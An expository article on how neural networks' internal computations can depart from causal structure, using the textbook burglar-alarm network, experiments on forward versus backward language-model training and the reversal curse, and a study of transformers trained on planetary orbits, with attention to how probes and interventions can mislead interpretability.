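# Neural network representations that depart from causal structure, and how they mislead interpretability

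## Causal order and order of computation

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, using weights that training has adjusted until the outputs fit a set of examples. Along the way, it computes thousands or millions of intermediate numbers. Interpretability is the study of these numbers, and much of it involves matching them to things in the world, such as the position of a piece on a board or the mood of a reviewer. When researchers find a match, they may also assume that the network's computation mirrors how the world works, with causes computed first and effects computed from them.

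A network can predict accurately without representing the causal process that produced its data. It can work from effects back to causes, or use quantities that play no part in that process. This raises the questions of whether networks learn such shortcuts because they are easier to compute, and what researchers get wrong when they overlook them. Both questions require some vocabulary from probability theory and the theory of causation.

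### One distribution, many orders

The joint probability distribution of a set of variables gives a probability to every combination of their values. Anyone who has it can work out the probability of any variable given any others. The chain rule splits it into factors, where P(a | b) means the probability of a given b:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This identity holds for any ordering of the variables. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. If the ordering follows the arrows, each variable can be conditioned only on its direct causes (its "parents"), and the resulting product is called the causal factorization. An anti-causal factorization of the same joint probability puts effects first and conditions causes on their effects.

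The usual example is a burglar alarm. In *Probabilistic Reasoning*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, a burglary or a minor earthquake can set off the alarm in a house, and two neighbours, John and Mary, have promised to phone the owner when they hear it. John sometimes mistakes a ringing telephone for the alarm, and Mary sometimes fails to hear the alarm because she likes loud music. The chapter's lecture slides, *Bayesian networks*, give a burglary a probability of 0.001 and an earthquake 0.002. The alarm rings with probability 0.95 if both happen, 0.94 after a burglary alone, 0.29 after an earthquake alone and 0.001 after neither. John calls with probability 0.90 if the alarm rings and 0.05 if it does not, and Mary calls with probability 0.70 if it rings and 0.01 if it does not.

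That makes ten numbers, because a yes/no variable with k parents needs 2ᵏ of them, one for each combination of the parents' values. Suppose the order is instead Mary, John, alarm, burglary, earthquake. John's call then needs two numbers, because a call from Mary makes the alarm more likely, which makes a call from John more likely. The alarm needs four. Burglary needs two, because the calls add no information about it once the state of the alarm is known. Earthquake needs four, because a burglary would explain the alarm and make an earthquake less likely. If the alarm comes last, nothing simplifies, and the network needs as many numbers as a full list of the joint distribution.

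| Order of the variables | Numbers needed for each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary, earthquake, alarm, John, Mary | 1 + 1 + 4 + 2 + 2 | 10 |
| Mary, John, alarm, burglary, earthquake | 1 + 2 + 4 + 2 + 4 | 13 |
| Mary, John, earthquake, burglary, alarm | 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 | 31 |

All three versions yield the same joint distribution. For example, in the causal order, the probability that the alarm rings and both neighbours call, but there is neither a burglary nor an earthquake, is 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.998, or about 0.00063. In the order that starts with Mary, the factors are 0.0117 (Mary calls), 0.178 (John calls, given that she does), 0.761 (the alarm, given both calls), 0.626 (no burglary, given the alarm) and 0.632 (no earthquake, given the alarm and no burglary). Their product is also about 0.00063.

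### What observation leaves open

Every order gives the same probabilities, so accurate prediction alone cannot show which order is causal. In *Causality*, Pearl (2019) uses the example of fire and smoke. With suitable probabilities, a model with an arrow from smoke to fire fits the observations exactly as well as one with an arrow from fire to smoke, but clearing the smoke does not put out the fire.

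The difference appears under intervention, which means setting a variable by outside action and observing what changes. To represent this in a causal graph, one deletes the arrows into that variable, fixes its value and leaves everything else unchanged. Suppose a technician sets off the alarm as a test. In the causal graph, the arrows from burglary and earthquake to the alarm disappear, and the probability of a burglary stays at 0.001. In the 13-number graph, burglary is downstream of the alarm, so reading the arrows as causal would imply that the test raises the probability of a burglary to 0.37. That figure is right for an owner who only hears the alarm, but for an owner who knows about the technician the probability is still 0.001.

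Although ten is fewer than thirteen, the shortest description need not give the causal order. Commenters debated this under *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal*, a forum post that builds two graphs from one table of data about rain, a sprinkler and a wet, slippery pavement. One commenter counted eight numbers for the sensible graph and nine for the one in which wet pavements cause rain, and took this as a reason to favour the sensible graph before any intervention. Another renamed the four variables camping, swimming, s'mores and tiredness, which makes the nine-number graph the plausible one even though the data are the same.

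The reply was that real data on camping would hardly show tiredness and swimming to be exactly independent, as the table requires. Pearl and Russell (2010) give the general form of this reply in *Bayesian Networks*. Suppose a bell rings if either of two fair coins shows heads. The coins are independent of each other, and each is correlated with the bell. A graph in which the bell is the cause can reproduce this pattern only with finely tuned probabilities, and the slightest change in them breaks the match. So some patterns of dependence do indicate causal direction, assuming such coincidences do not occur in nature. But the evidence is often weak. A commenter noted that if each link has a small strength e, the correlation that reveals the direction is of order e², which is hard to distinguish from zero. With only two variables, there is no such pattern to test, as *On Causal and Anticausal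 Learning* (2012) observes.

None of this determines what a neural network will learn. Networks do not store tables of conditional probabilities, and an order that gives a short table may not be easy to learn through training. When several solutions fit the data, which one the network learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to learn some kinds of solution over others.

### Cheap for which question

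The ten numbers specify the whole joint distribution. The owner at work only wants to know the probability of a burglary given who has called, which takes four numbers.

| Who calls | Probability of a burglary |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.284 |
| Mary only | 0.0069 |
| John only | 0.0051 |
| Neither | 0.00009 |

Computing the first entry from the causal factorization requires multiplying the five factors for every combination of burglary, earthquake and alarm, adding up the results and dividing. For large graphs such sums can become intractable; Pearl and Russell note that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no efficient method for all cases is known. With the table, the same entry takes a single look-up. The table cannot answer other questions, such as whether there was an earthquake, and all four entries go out of date if burglary becomes more common. But if a network is trained only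 on this question, training does not reward it for representing anything more.

With twenty neighbours, however, the table has over a million entries, while the causal factorization needs only 46 numbers. A third method needs just 23, provided that the neighbours call independently given the state of the alarm. Each call then adds a fixed amount to the log-odds that the alarm rang. One can therefore add up the evidence for the alarm, which takes 21 numbers, and then compute the probability of burglary from that of the alarm, which takes two more. This method uses a real variable, the alarm, but every step runs from effect to cause.

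### The world's graph and the network's graph

A network that follows this route computes its internal quantities in the order calls, alarm, burglary. This order of computation is the reverse of the causal order in the world. The two orders belong to two different graphs, which are easy to confuse because both are causal graphs, one of the network's computation and the other of the world.

The arrows of the alarm diagram stand for physical influence between events at the house. Pearl and Russell stress that such diagrams are "direct representations of the world, not of reasoning processes", and that reasoning can run along an arrow in either direction. The second graph describes the network itself as a physical or mathematical object. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in the field, follows common practice in treating a network and its inputs as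 a causal model whose variables are the network's internal numbers and whose causal graph is its computation graph. Changing one internal number changes the numbers computed from it. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that interventions on single neurons in a simple layered network merely reproduce its architecture, with each neuron affecting the ones downstream of it. The terminology does little to distinguish the two graphs, and the glossary of *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) has "Causal/Computation Graph" as a single entry.

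In the alarm example, switching on the input for John's call raises the network's estimated probability of a burglary, because the network computes that estimate from the call. But persuading John to make a prank call would not cause a burglary, because in the world the burglary leads to the call. An experimenter who found the first result and reported that the network "believes calls cause burglaries" would have mistaken the network's computational graph for a causal graph.

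Anything that perceives has to work from effects to causes, so the backward order is not a defect. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) uses the example of brightness. The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on the illumination and on how much the surface reflects, and the visual system has to recover both from a noisy observation. People recognise scenes within a few hundred milliseconds, which leaves time for about one pass from the evidence to its interpretation. The paper proposes learning the backward conditional probabilities in advance, so that each new observation needs little work. *Generative Models for Active Vision* similarly describes recognition as undoing, level by level, the steps that produced an image, and conjectures that this is why deep networks do so well at vision. The backward direction can even make learning easier.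 According to *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), unlabelled examples can help a system that predicts causes from effects, because the distribution of the effects carries information about the link it has to learn. In the forward direction, the distribution of the causes carries no such information if causes and mechanisms are independent.

A reversal goes wrong if it only flips the arrows. Burglary and earthquake are independent, but they become dependent once the alarm has rung. With the textbook's figures, an earthquake then has probability 0.37 if there was no burglary and 0.002 if there was one. A graph with flipped arrows and no link between the two would give 0.23 in both cases. *Faithful Inversion of Generative Models for Effective Amortized Inference* (Webb, Goliński and colleagues, 2017) shows that common methods for backward inference make this kind of mistake, and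 that adding network capacity does not fix it. The paper's algorithm adds the missing links and no unnecessary ones. It can keep the original order of the hidden variables or reverse it, and for an arbitrary graph nobody can say in advance which order will give the more compact result.

### Four departures from causal structure

Reversal is one of four ways in which a network's computation can depart from the causal structure of the world.

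- *Reversed order*: the network computes an effect first and derives the cause from it. A network that estimates from the phone calls whether the alarm rang, and from that whether there was a burglary, does this.
- *Regrouped steps*: the network combines events in groups and skips the intermediate states the world passed through. To find a bank balance at the end of the month, it might total the deposits, total the withdrawals and subtract, without ever computing a balance the account had in between.
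- *Substituted variables*: the network uses quantities that predict well but do not drive the process. It might forecast the next high tide from the times of the last few, with no quantity for the moon.
- *Omitted links*: the network treats dependent parts of the world as independent. The textbook's own alarm graph does so, since neighbours who feel an earthquake might not bother to call, and the chapter argues that so weak a link may not be worth the extra numbers.

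A single network can show several of these departures at once, and some do more harm than others. The bank balance comes out exactly right, while an omitted link lowers accuracy somewhat even on familiar data.

### Tools for looking inside

The data for detecting any of this are a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally for a given input. The weights, by contrast, are the same for every input once training is over. A layer's activations form a long list, and a quantity of interest may be spread over many entries.

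A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from activations. Researchers usually keep it linear, a weighted sum, to limit what the probe itself can compute. A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. Suppose a network copies the two calls into its first layer and then applies the four-entry table. A linear probe on that layer can detect the alarm as well as the calls permit, by reporting an alarm when both neighbours have called, even though the network has no variable for the alarm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a simple probe recovered sentiment with better than trivial accuracy from a language model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews, even though the model had random weights and had learned nothing. The paper recommends comparing every such result with the result from a randomized copy of the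 same network.

An interchange intervention tests whether a network uses a representation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines such an intervention as fixing variables to the values they would take on a different input. Suppose a researcher suspects that certain activations hold the network's estimate of whether the alarm went off. She runs the network on a day without calls, replaces only those activations with the ones from a day when both neighbours called, and lets the computation continue. If she is right, the output should move from 0.00009 to 0.284. (When a simple algorithm predicts the effect of every matching intervention on the network, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.) A positive result would place the alarm estimate upstream of the burglary estimate in the network, but would give no evidence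 about the order of events at the house.

A world model is an internal representation of the state of the process behind the data, which the network uses for its outputs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define testable conditions for one. A simple function must map the activations to a simplified state of the world. To count as *learned*, the state must not be readable from the raw input by an equally simple function, which rules out the probe on the copied calls. To count as *emergent*, it must not be readable from the output either, because then the task itself would have forced it. To count as *causal*, it must make a predictable difference to some aspect of the output. Their example is a 2017 network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked the writer's sentiment. The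 network produced negative text when experimenters held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. The definition deliberately covers only states of the world, not what actions would do to them, so a network could meet all the conditions without containing anything that distinguishes a cause from a symptom.

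## Language models trained to predict text forwards and backwards

A language model assigns a probability to a text by predicting it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most models start at the first token, but the chain rule of probability allows any order and gives the same product. Every order therefore leaves the same amount to predict, even if one is harder to learn. Training networks on reversed text can test whether they learn to predict in some directions more easily than in others.

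### The same network on reversed text

Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, trained pairs of networks with identical architecture, settings and data. One network in each pair learned to predict the next token, while the other received the same stretches of text with the tokens reversed and learned to predict the previous token. In the main comparison, each network had 405 million parameters (adjustable weights), processed 256 tokens at a time and trained on about 27 billion tokens of web text.

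The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual token, averaged over text held back from training. It is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The loss for English was 2.88 forwards and 2.902 backwards, and for French it was 2.788 forwards and 2.862 backwards. The English losses are equivalent to choosing among 17.8 equally likely tokens forwards and 18.2 backwards.

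The gap is small, but it is larger than the variation between training runs. Four runs on Greek from different random starting weights gave losses of 2.802 ± 0.005 forwards and 2.871 ± 0.003 backwards. The forward direction had the lower loss in all eleven languages tested, and also in two older architectures once the networks were large enough. It kept its advantage when the experimenters rebuilt the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, from reversed text.

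The gap grew with the length of the context, from 16 tokens to 512. With a context of two tokens a network could learn only how often pairs occur, which is equally easy both ways. The gap also grew with the size of the network:

| Parameters | Extra backward loss, English | Extra backward loss, French |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | −0.33% | +0.15% |
| 22 million | +0.11% | +1.49% |
| 162 million | +0.49% | +2.07% |
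| 405 million | +0.76% | +2.65% |

Both trends suggest that the asymmetry comes from relations between distant parts of a text, which small networks and short contexts miss.

### Equal in theory, unequal in training

*Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) argues that the standard training objective does not favour either direction, because a body of text and its reversal give the same loss once tokens and positions are relabelled. The paper predicts that matched forward and backward training runs will have indistinguishable learning curves.

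The lowest loss that any predictor could reach is indeed the same in both directions, but the proof does not show that the two directions are equally learnable. It reverses the attention mask (the rule that lets each position draw only on earlier ones) along with the text. With both reversed, the network predicts every token from the same context as before, so the loss cannot change. A real backward model keeps the ordinary mask and has to predict each token from those that follow it in the original text, a task the proof does not cover.

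Most later experiments found the gap again. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, trained 27 versions of GPT-2 on neuroscience papers, using three sizes, three token orders and three random initializations. Forward models had the lowest loss, and the gap between them and backward models grew with size, from 0.19 to 0.67 times its standard deviation across texts. The third order shuffled the tokens of every passage by one fixed permutation, and it did worse than either of the others by more than two standard deviations. Luo and colleagues connect this to broken grammatical links and to the network's tendency to attend mostly to very near and very distant tokens. Token order can evidently raise loss for reasons unrelated to cause and effect.

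In *Reversal Blessing*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared forward and backward models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. On English text, the backward models' loss was 2.1% to 2.4% higher than the forward models', but they did better on four of eleven multiple-choice tests. The forward models scored each answer given the question, while the backward models scored the question given each answer. The second method avoids some distortions from the wording of the answers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training direction from that of the scoring method.

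Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, also found a higher loss for their backward models. At 7 billion parameters, the backward model scored 1.2% on a programming test, while the forward model scored 13.4%. They attribute the higher loss to the preceding text being, on average, more informative about a token than the following text. That cannot be the explanation, because by the chain rule the tokens' uncertainties add up to the same total in both directions.

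*Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports the main contrary result. When training started from scratch on both forward and reversed text, the loss curves for the two directions nearly coincided. A difference below one percent, like the one in English above, would be hard to see in such curves. Yu and colleagues also compared individual documents and found that more than half were easier to predict backwards. For example, an article about ladybirds in the garden was easier backwards, and a page from a software manual was easier forwards. Luo and colleagues object that part of this analysis left out the first and last tokens, so the two totals no longer measure the same thing. Even so, the average gap could easily be small while individual documents differ greatly in both directions.

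### Multiplying and factoring

One direction may be harder to learn, even though both carry the same information, because it requires a harder computation. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this with 100 million strings, each containing two primes below 100,000, the smaller (p) before the larger (q), and then their product. They wrote the product's digits in reverse order, which helps networks multiply.

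When the text is read forwards, the primes come first and are unpredictable, but they determine the product. When it is read backwards, the only uncertainty is in the product, which determines the primes because a number has only one prime factorization. The lowest possible total loss is 17.64 nats in both directions.

| Loss in nats | p | q | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible, forwards | 8.98 | 8.67 | 0 | 17.64 |
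| Forward network | 8.98 | 8.67 | 4.55 | 22.2 |
| Best possible, backwards | 0 | 0 | 17.64 | 17.64 |
| Backward network | 0.02 | 8.41 | 21.56 | 30.2 |

(The backward total is the paper's own figure; the three entries add up to 29.99.)

The forward network predicted the primes as well as possible and learned to multiply, though imperfectly. The backward network learned to divide, predicting p almost perfectly from the product and q, but it did not learn to factor. Its loss on q, the larger factor, was 8.41 nats, compared with 8.98 for a predictor that ignored the product. It therefore extracted only 0.57 nats of information about q from the product, even though the product completely determines q.

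The network could do even that without factoring. A product close to ten billion requires two primes close to 100,000, so the size of the product alone narrows down q. If the primes were spread evenly below 100,000, knowing the product's size would reduce uncertainty about q by 0.577 nats, almost exactly the reduction the network achieved. A probe for q on the backward network's activations could beat chance for the same reason, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the network had learned to factor.

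Luo and colleagues object that this experiment reverses the logical task instead of the token sequence. That seems mistaken, because both networks receive the same tokens and have the same optimum. A better objection is that the strings always put the factors first, so the forward network always gets the easier computation. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training networks on four-digit multiplication, written with either the factors or the product first, and giving them questions with four options. With the factors first, the forward network was right 99.8% of the time and the backward network 59.7%. With the product first, the backward network was always right and the forward network was right 97.8% of the time. In both cases, the training loss was 0.86 for the network that had to multiply and 0.94 for the other. The advantage in this experiment therefore depended on the computation,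 and rewriting the equation moved it to the other direction.

### Sparse maps and their inverses

Few sentences contain a factoring problem, so Papadopoulos and colleagues also offer a more general explanation. It uses artificial strings, each made of a list of random bits x followed by a list y of the same length. Each bit of y is the sum of certain bits of x, added without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0. A square matrix of zeros and ones specifies which bits of x are added to get each bit of y. The map from x to y is sparse if the matrix has few ones.

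A sparse matrix usually has a denser inverse. In simulations with 30 × 30 matrices, adding a few 1s to the matrix added many more to its inverse, until about 450 entries, half of the total, were 1s. In tests with 25 bits, sparser maps were also easier for a network to learn. If language consists largely of relations that are sparse in the forward direction, models trained to predict text backwards will have to learn denser relations.

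The paper's argument for expecting forward sparsity is a thought experiment about teaching. Suppose Alice and Bob both predict forwards, and Alice teaches Bob a new way of speaking by giving examples. She can succeed only if the change is sparse in the forward direction, so a language will accumulate changes of that kind. In a small test, the forward network also adapted slightly faster to such changes. Nobody has measured the sparsity of a natural language in this sense.

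The argument may also apply to the world beyond text. If each effect has only a few direct causes, the map from causes to effects is sparse, and the map from effects to causes should usually be denser and harder to learn, though some ordinary cases are exceptions.

### A process that is sparser backwards

Imagine 25 buttons in a row with a lamp beside each. Every lamp has wires to its own button and to all the buttons before it, and lights up if an odd number of them are pressed. With xᵢ for the buttons and yᵢ for the lamps, each effect is the running sum of all the causes so far:

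yᵢ = x₁ + x₂ + … + xᵢ (in binary arithmetic without carrying)

For example, the presses 1, 0, 1, 1 give the lamps 1, 1, 0, 1. The forward matrix has a one for every button that reaches a lamp, which makes 1 + 2 + … + 25 = 325. To recover the buttons, one only has to compare neighbouring lamps, because a lamp differs from the one before it exactly when its own button is pressed:

x₁ = y₁, and xᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ for every later button

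This matrix has 1 + 24 × 2 = 49 ones. Measured by sparsity, the anti-causal map is much the simpler of the two.

Working out each lamp separately in the forward direction takes 300 additions. But each running sum is the previous sum plus one new bit, yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ, so reusing earlier results reduces this to 24, the same number as in the backward direction. A forward language model can do this because the earlier lamps are already in the text when it predicts the next one.

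Which direction counts as efficient depends on the kind of circuit allowed. If a circuit must produce all its outputs at once, using layers of two-input gates, one layer is enough to recover the buttons from the lamps. Computing the lamps from the buttons takes at least five layers, because the last lamp depends on 25 buttons and each layer can at most double the number of inputs that affect an output.

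The shortcut also departs from causal structure. No wire runs from one lamp to another, so a network that uses the shortcut computes one effect from another effect. A single lamp that switches between on and off at every press would produce identical data, but for that device the same formula would follow the causal graph, because the lamp's earlier state is a cause of its later one.

Asymmetry also arises when different causes have the same effect. *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) tested this with 40,000 pairs of random strings. When five inputs shared each output, even a perfect model predicting the input from the output would have a loss of 1.61 nats, because it could only guess among the five. After subtracting this unavoidable loss, a transformer's loss was still 1.16 nats higher in this direction than in the other. The gap was only 0.22 nats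 for a plain network without a left-to-right mask.

The paper attributes most of the gap between the two directions to the transformer. As a control, it cites a case where each output had a single input and the gap vanished. But the loss in that case was 3.60 nats in both directions, when zero was possible, so the network had learned neither direction well. The gap also shrank to 0.06 nats when training started from an already trained GPT-2. The architecture may matter, but how much is uncertain.

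### Text order and causal order

The forward direction of text is not necessarily the causal direction. A newspaper report may open by saying that a bridge is closed and mention two sentences later that a lorry struck it. The forward model then has to predict the cause from the effect, while the backward model does the reverse. The losses reported above average over texts that put the cause first and texts that put the effect first, and they also reflect grammar, formatting and style.

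*Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (Sagawa, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the order of events. Five language models each wrote 100 four-sentence stories in which one event leads to the next (a glass slips, falls, breaks and leaves a stain) and 100 sets of four unrelated facts. Sagawa compared the probabilities GPT-2 gave to each text and to its reverse. When the tokens were reversed, the difference mostly reflected the damage to the grammar. Reversing only the order of the sentences lowered the probability more for the causal stories than for the unrelated facts, whichever model had written them. A larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, gave the same pattern.

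However, GPT-2 was trained only on forward text, so this test measures how unusual a reversed story is, not how hard it would be to learn from reversed stories. People tend to narrate events in the order they happened, and that convention alone could produce the result.

We also cannot infer a model's order of computation from its order of prediction. When a forward model has processed the whole report about the bridge, its layers might represent the collision first and derive the closure from it, or the other way round, and we cannot tell which from losses.

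### Facts learned in one direction

Direction makes a much larger difference to the recall of facts. A model trained on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" may complete it correctly and still fail when asked who directed the film. Researchers call this the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) cautions that the reversed question must follow from the fact, which swapping the two terms does not guarantee. For example, the fact that all whales are mammals does not imply that all mammals are whales.

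Neither half of such a fact causes the other. As with the alarm, the joint probability is enough to answer both questions, but a network trained in one direction may not learn to answer in the other. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training on forward facts alone leaves the weights needed for the reversed question at zero, so the right answer scores no higher than the wrong ones.

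Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined what changes when a network can answer questions about a fact in both directions. One data set covered 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations. Nearly every fact appeared in both directions, which showed how each relation inverts, but 200 facts appeared only in the forward direction. Networks trained to predict the next token got almost none of the reversed questions about those 200 facts right. Networks trained instead to fill in hidden words, using the text on both sides, got 100% right, and 86% on a set of fictional celebrities. Accuracy fell to zero when the experimenters never hid the name that the reversed question asks for, which showed that the network had to be trained to predict that name from the rest of the sentence.

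The backward models of Yin and colleagues fit this pattern. Given the words "is the author of Harry Potter", one of them predicted "J.K. Rowling", and the paper presents this as a natural resolution of the reversal curse. But a backward model learns exactly this prediction when it trains on the sentence "J.K. Rowling is the author of Harry Potter". It would probably have the opposite weakness and struggle with sentences that name the book first.

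Coda-Forno and colleagues found little sign that a network that answers both questions holds a single representation of the fact and reads it in either direction, although an observer might infer this from its answers. The activations for a fact and for its reverse were far apart. The researchers trained a linear probe to distinguish the difference between a fact and its reverse from the difference between two separate facts. For one training method, the probe could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts, and for the other, it mostly confused them with pairs of facts about the same entity. The results are consistent with a separate entry for each direction, although a linear probe cannot rule out a more complicated rule that connects the two.

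## Predicting planetary orbits with forces or with ellipses

It is hard to say whether a language model follows the causal process behind a newspaper article, because nobody can write that process down in full. Physicists can do this for a planet's motion. The planet's position relative to its star determines the pull of gravity, which changes the planet's velocity, and the velocity carries it to its next position. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where it would be next without knowing about the force. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from gravity. A network trained on orbits could use either method to predict them. If it used Kepler's, it would be a case of substituted variables, because an ellipse describes the motion but doesn't cause it.

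### A network trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters. The training data was 20 billion tokens from ten million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. Each sequence listed the x and y coordinates of every body at regular intervals, without masses or velocities, and the network learned to predict the next entry. The researchers turned coordinates into tokens by dividing the range from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun) into 7,000 bins.

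On new solar systems, the predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999). Compared with guessing that the planet stays where it is, their mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

### The inductive bias probe

To test whether the network had learned more than how to forecast well, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on another task. If that task comes with only a few examples, the network's answers on other inputs reveal its inductive bias.

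In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a planet and its star consists of their masses, relative position and relative velocity, which determine their later relative motion. If a network represents planetary motion in terms of this state, then after fine-tuning on a quantity that depends only on the state, it should give similar answers for similar states, even when the histories that led to them differ.

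The idea is simplest when there are only a few possible states. The researchers label each state 0 or 1 at random and fine-tune the network on some labelled inputs. It should then give the same label to two inputs in the same state. Over many random labellings, it should also often give different labels to inputs in different states. For orbits, where the state is six continuous numbers, the procedure is:

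1. Pick a random weighted sum of the six numbers, and compute it for one point in each of 100 orbit sequences.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network to predict these 100 values.
3. Repeat with new sums and new sequences until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
4. Run every copy on the same 2,000 held-out inputs, and measure how far apart the outputs are for each pair of inputs.
5. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the state directly, and compare the distances.

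The held-out inputs have no single right answer, so the method measures whether the network and the oracle treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. They did not match, and the network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

Despite its name, the inductive bias probe reads no activations. Vafa and colleagues see this as an advantage, because several descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activations, and an ordinary probe cannot tell which one the network uses. (They also applied the method to the board game Othello.)

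### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict force. For the eight planets of our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of single-planet systems. To see what law these predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits the data. They ran the search on five samples of solar systems. In the formulas, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

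| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas omit the distance. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) calls the orbit study the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation.

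Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five formulas describe the outputs of one fine-tuned network, which computes one fixed function. More likely, no short formula fits that function, so the search returned a different bad approximation for each sample. The network still failed to learn the true law, but the five formulas don't show that it contains five different laws.

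As a check, the researchers ran the same search on the predictions of an oracle that looked up the two most similar states in the training data. The search recovered Newton's law all five times. The examples were therefore sufficient for a learner that has the state, but the network had to infer the state from positions, and no learner could infer the planet's mass, m₁, from such an orbit. The gravitational force on a planet and its resistance to acceleration both grow in proportion to its mass, so its path hardly depends on that mass.

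The study addresses much of this objection in two ways. The training data included two labelled points from every test system, so the network could in principle have learned the constant factor for each. The researchers also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose visible motion around each other reveals both masses. This network did no better on the inductive bias probe, and the search returned a force proportional to m₁/exp(r).

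In a smaller experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions along an orbit and ten values of the force, without saying what those values represented. Most of the models' estimates for the other points were poor. All three could presumably have recited Newton's law, so a model's failure to extrapolate with a law does not rule out that it has learned the law in some other form.

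### Fine-tuning as a disturbance

Fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to test. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and argue that this change destroyed what the network had learned. Before fine-tuning, a linear probe on one of the deeper layers predicted the force with a correlation of 0.91 on 50 test sets with unfamiliar settings. After the whole network was fine-tuned, its own force predictions had a correlation of 0.05 with the true force. The neurons that changed most became worse at tracking speed and distance from the star, but not mass. Internò and colleagues attribute the loss to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

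The network evidently held more information about force than its fine-tuned outputs suggested. The same kind of probe reached a correlation of only 0.45 on the raw coordinates, so the network's layers had made force easier to recover. But the probe's correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, and its typical error was about 25%, which is far from an exact law. The result also does not refute Vafa and colleagues, who asked what the network builds on when it learns a new task. If a little training on forces is enough to make it discard speed and distance, its bias towards Newtonian mechanics was weak, whatever its activations contained.

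### Smooth coordinates and noisy contexts

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure in the network's design. The network divides a coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. Each token is represented by a list of numbers that is random at first, so the network has to learn which bins are neighbours during training. In the trained network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe could recover the coordinate from these lists with an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circle came out as four fuzzy clouds.

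Liu and colleagues call this a deal breaker, because gravity depends on distance and computing distance requires an accurate map. That seems too strong, since the network predicted positions almost perfectly and Internò and colleagues found that force became easier to read in deeper layers. The later layers must therefore make up for much of the map's inaccuracy.

Tests on simple sine waves showed what improves the map. With V bins and D training tokens, its error followed the rule

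1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

so twice as many bins require about 2.2 times as much data. The alternative is to drop the bins and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried that and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to accumulating errors. When the network continues an orbit from its own predictions, each small mistake feeds into the next step, until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Bins limit the damage because the output must always land on one of a fixed set of values.

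The remedy was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, the network with continuous coordinates outperformed the one with bins at every data set size. Without noise, it could do worse when there was a lot of data, as in the original study.

### Two positions or a hundred

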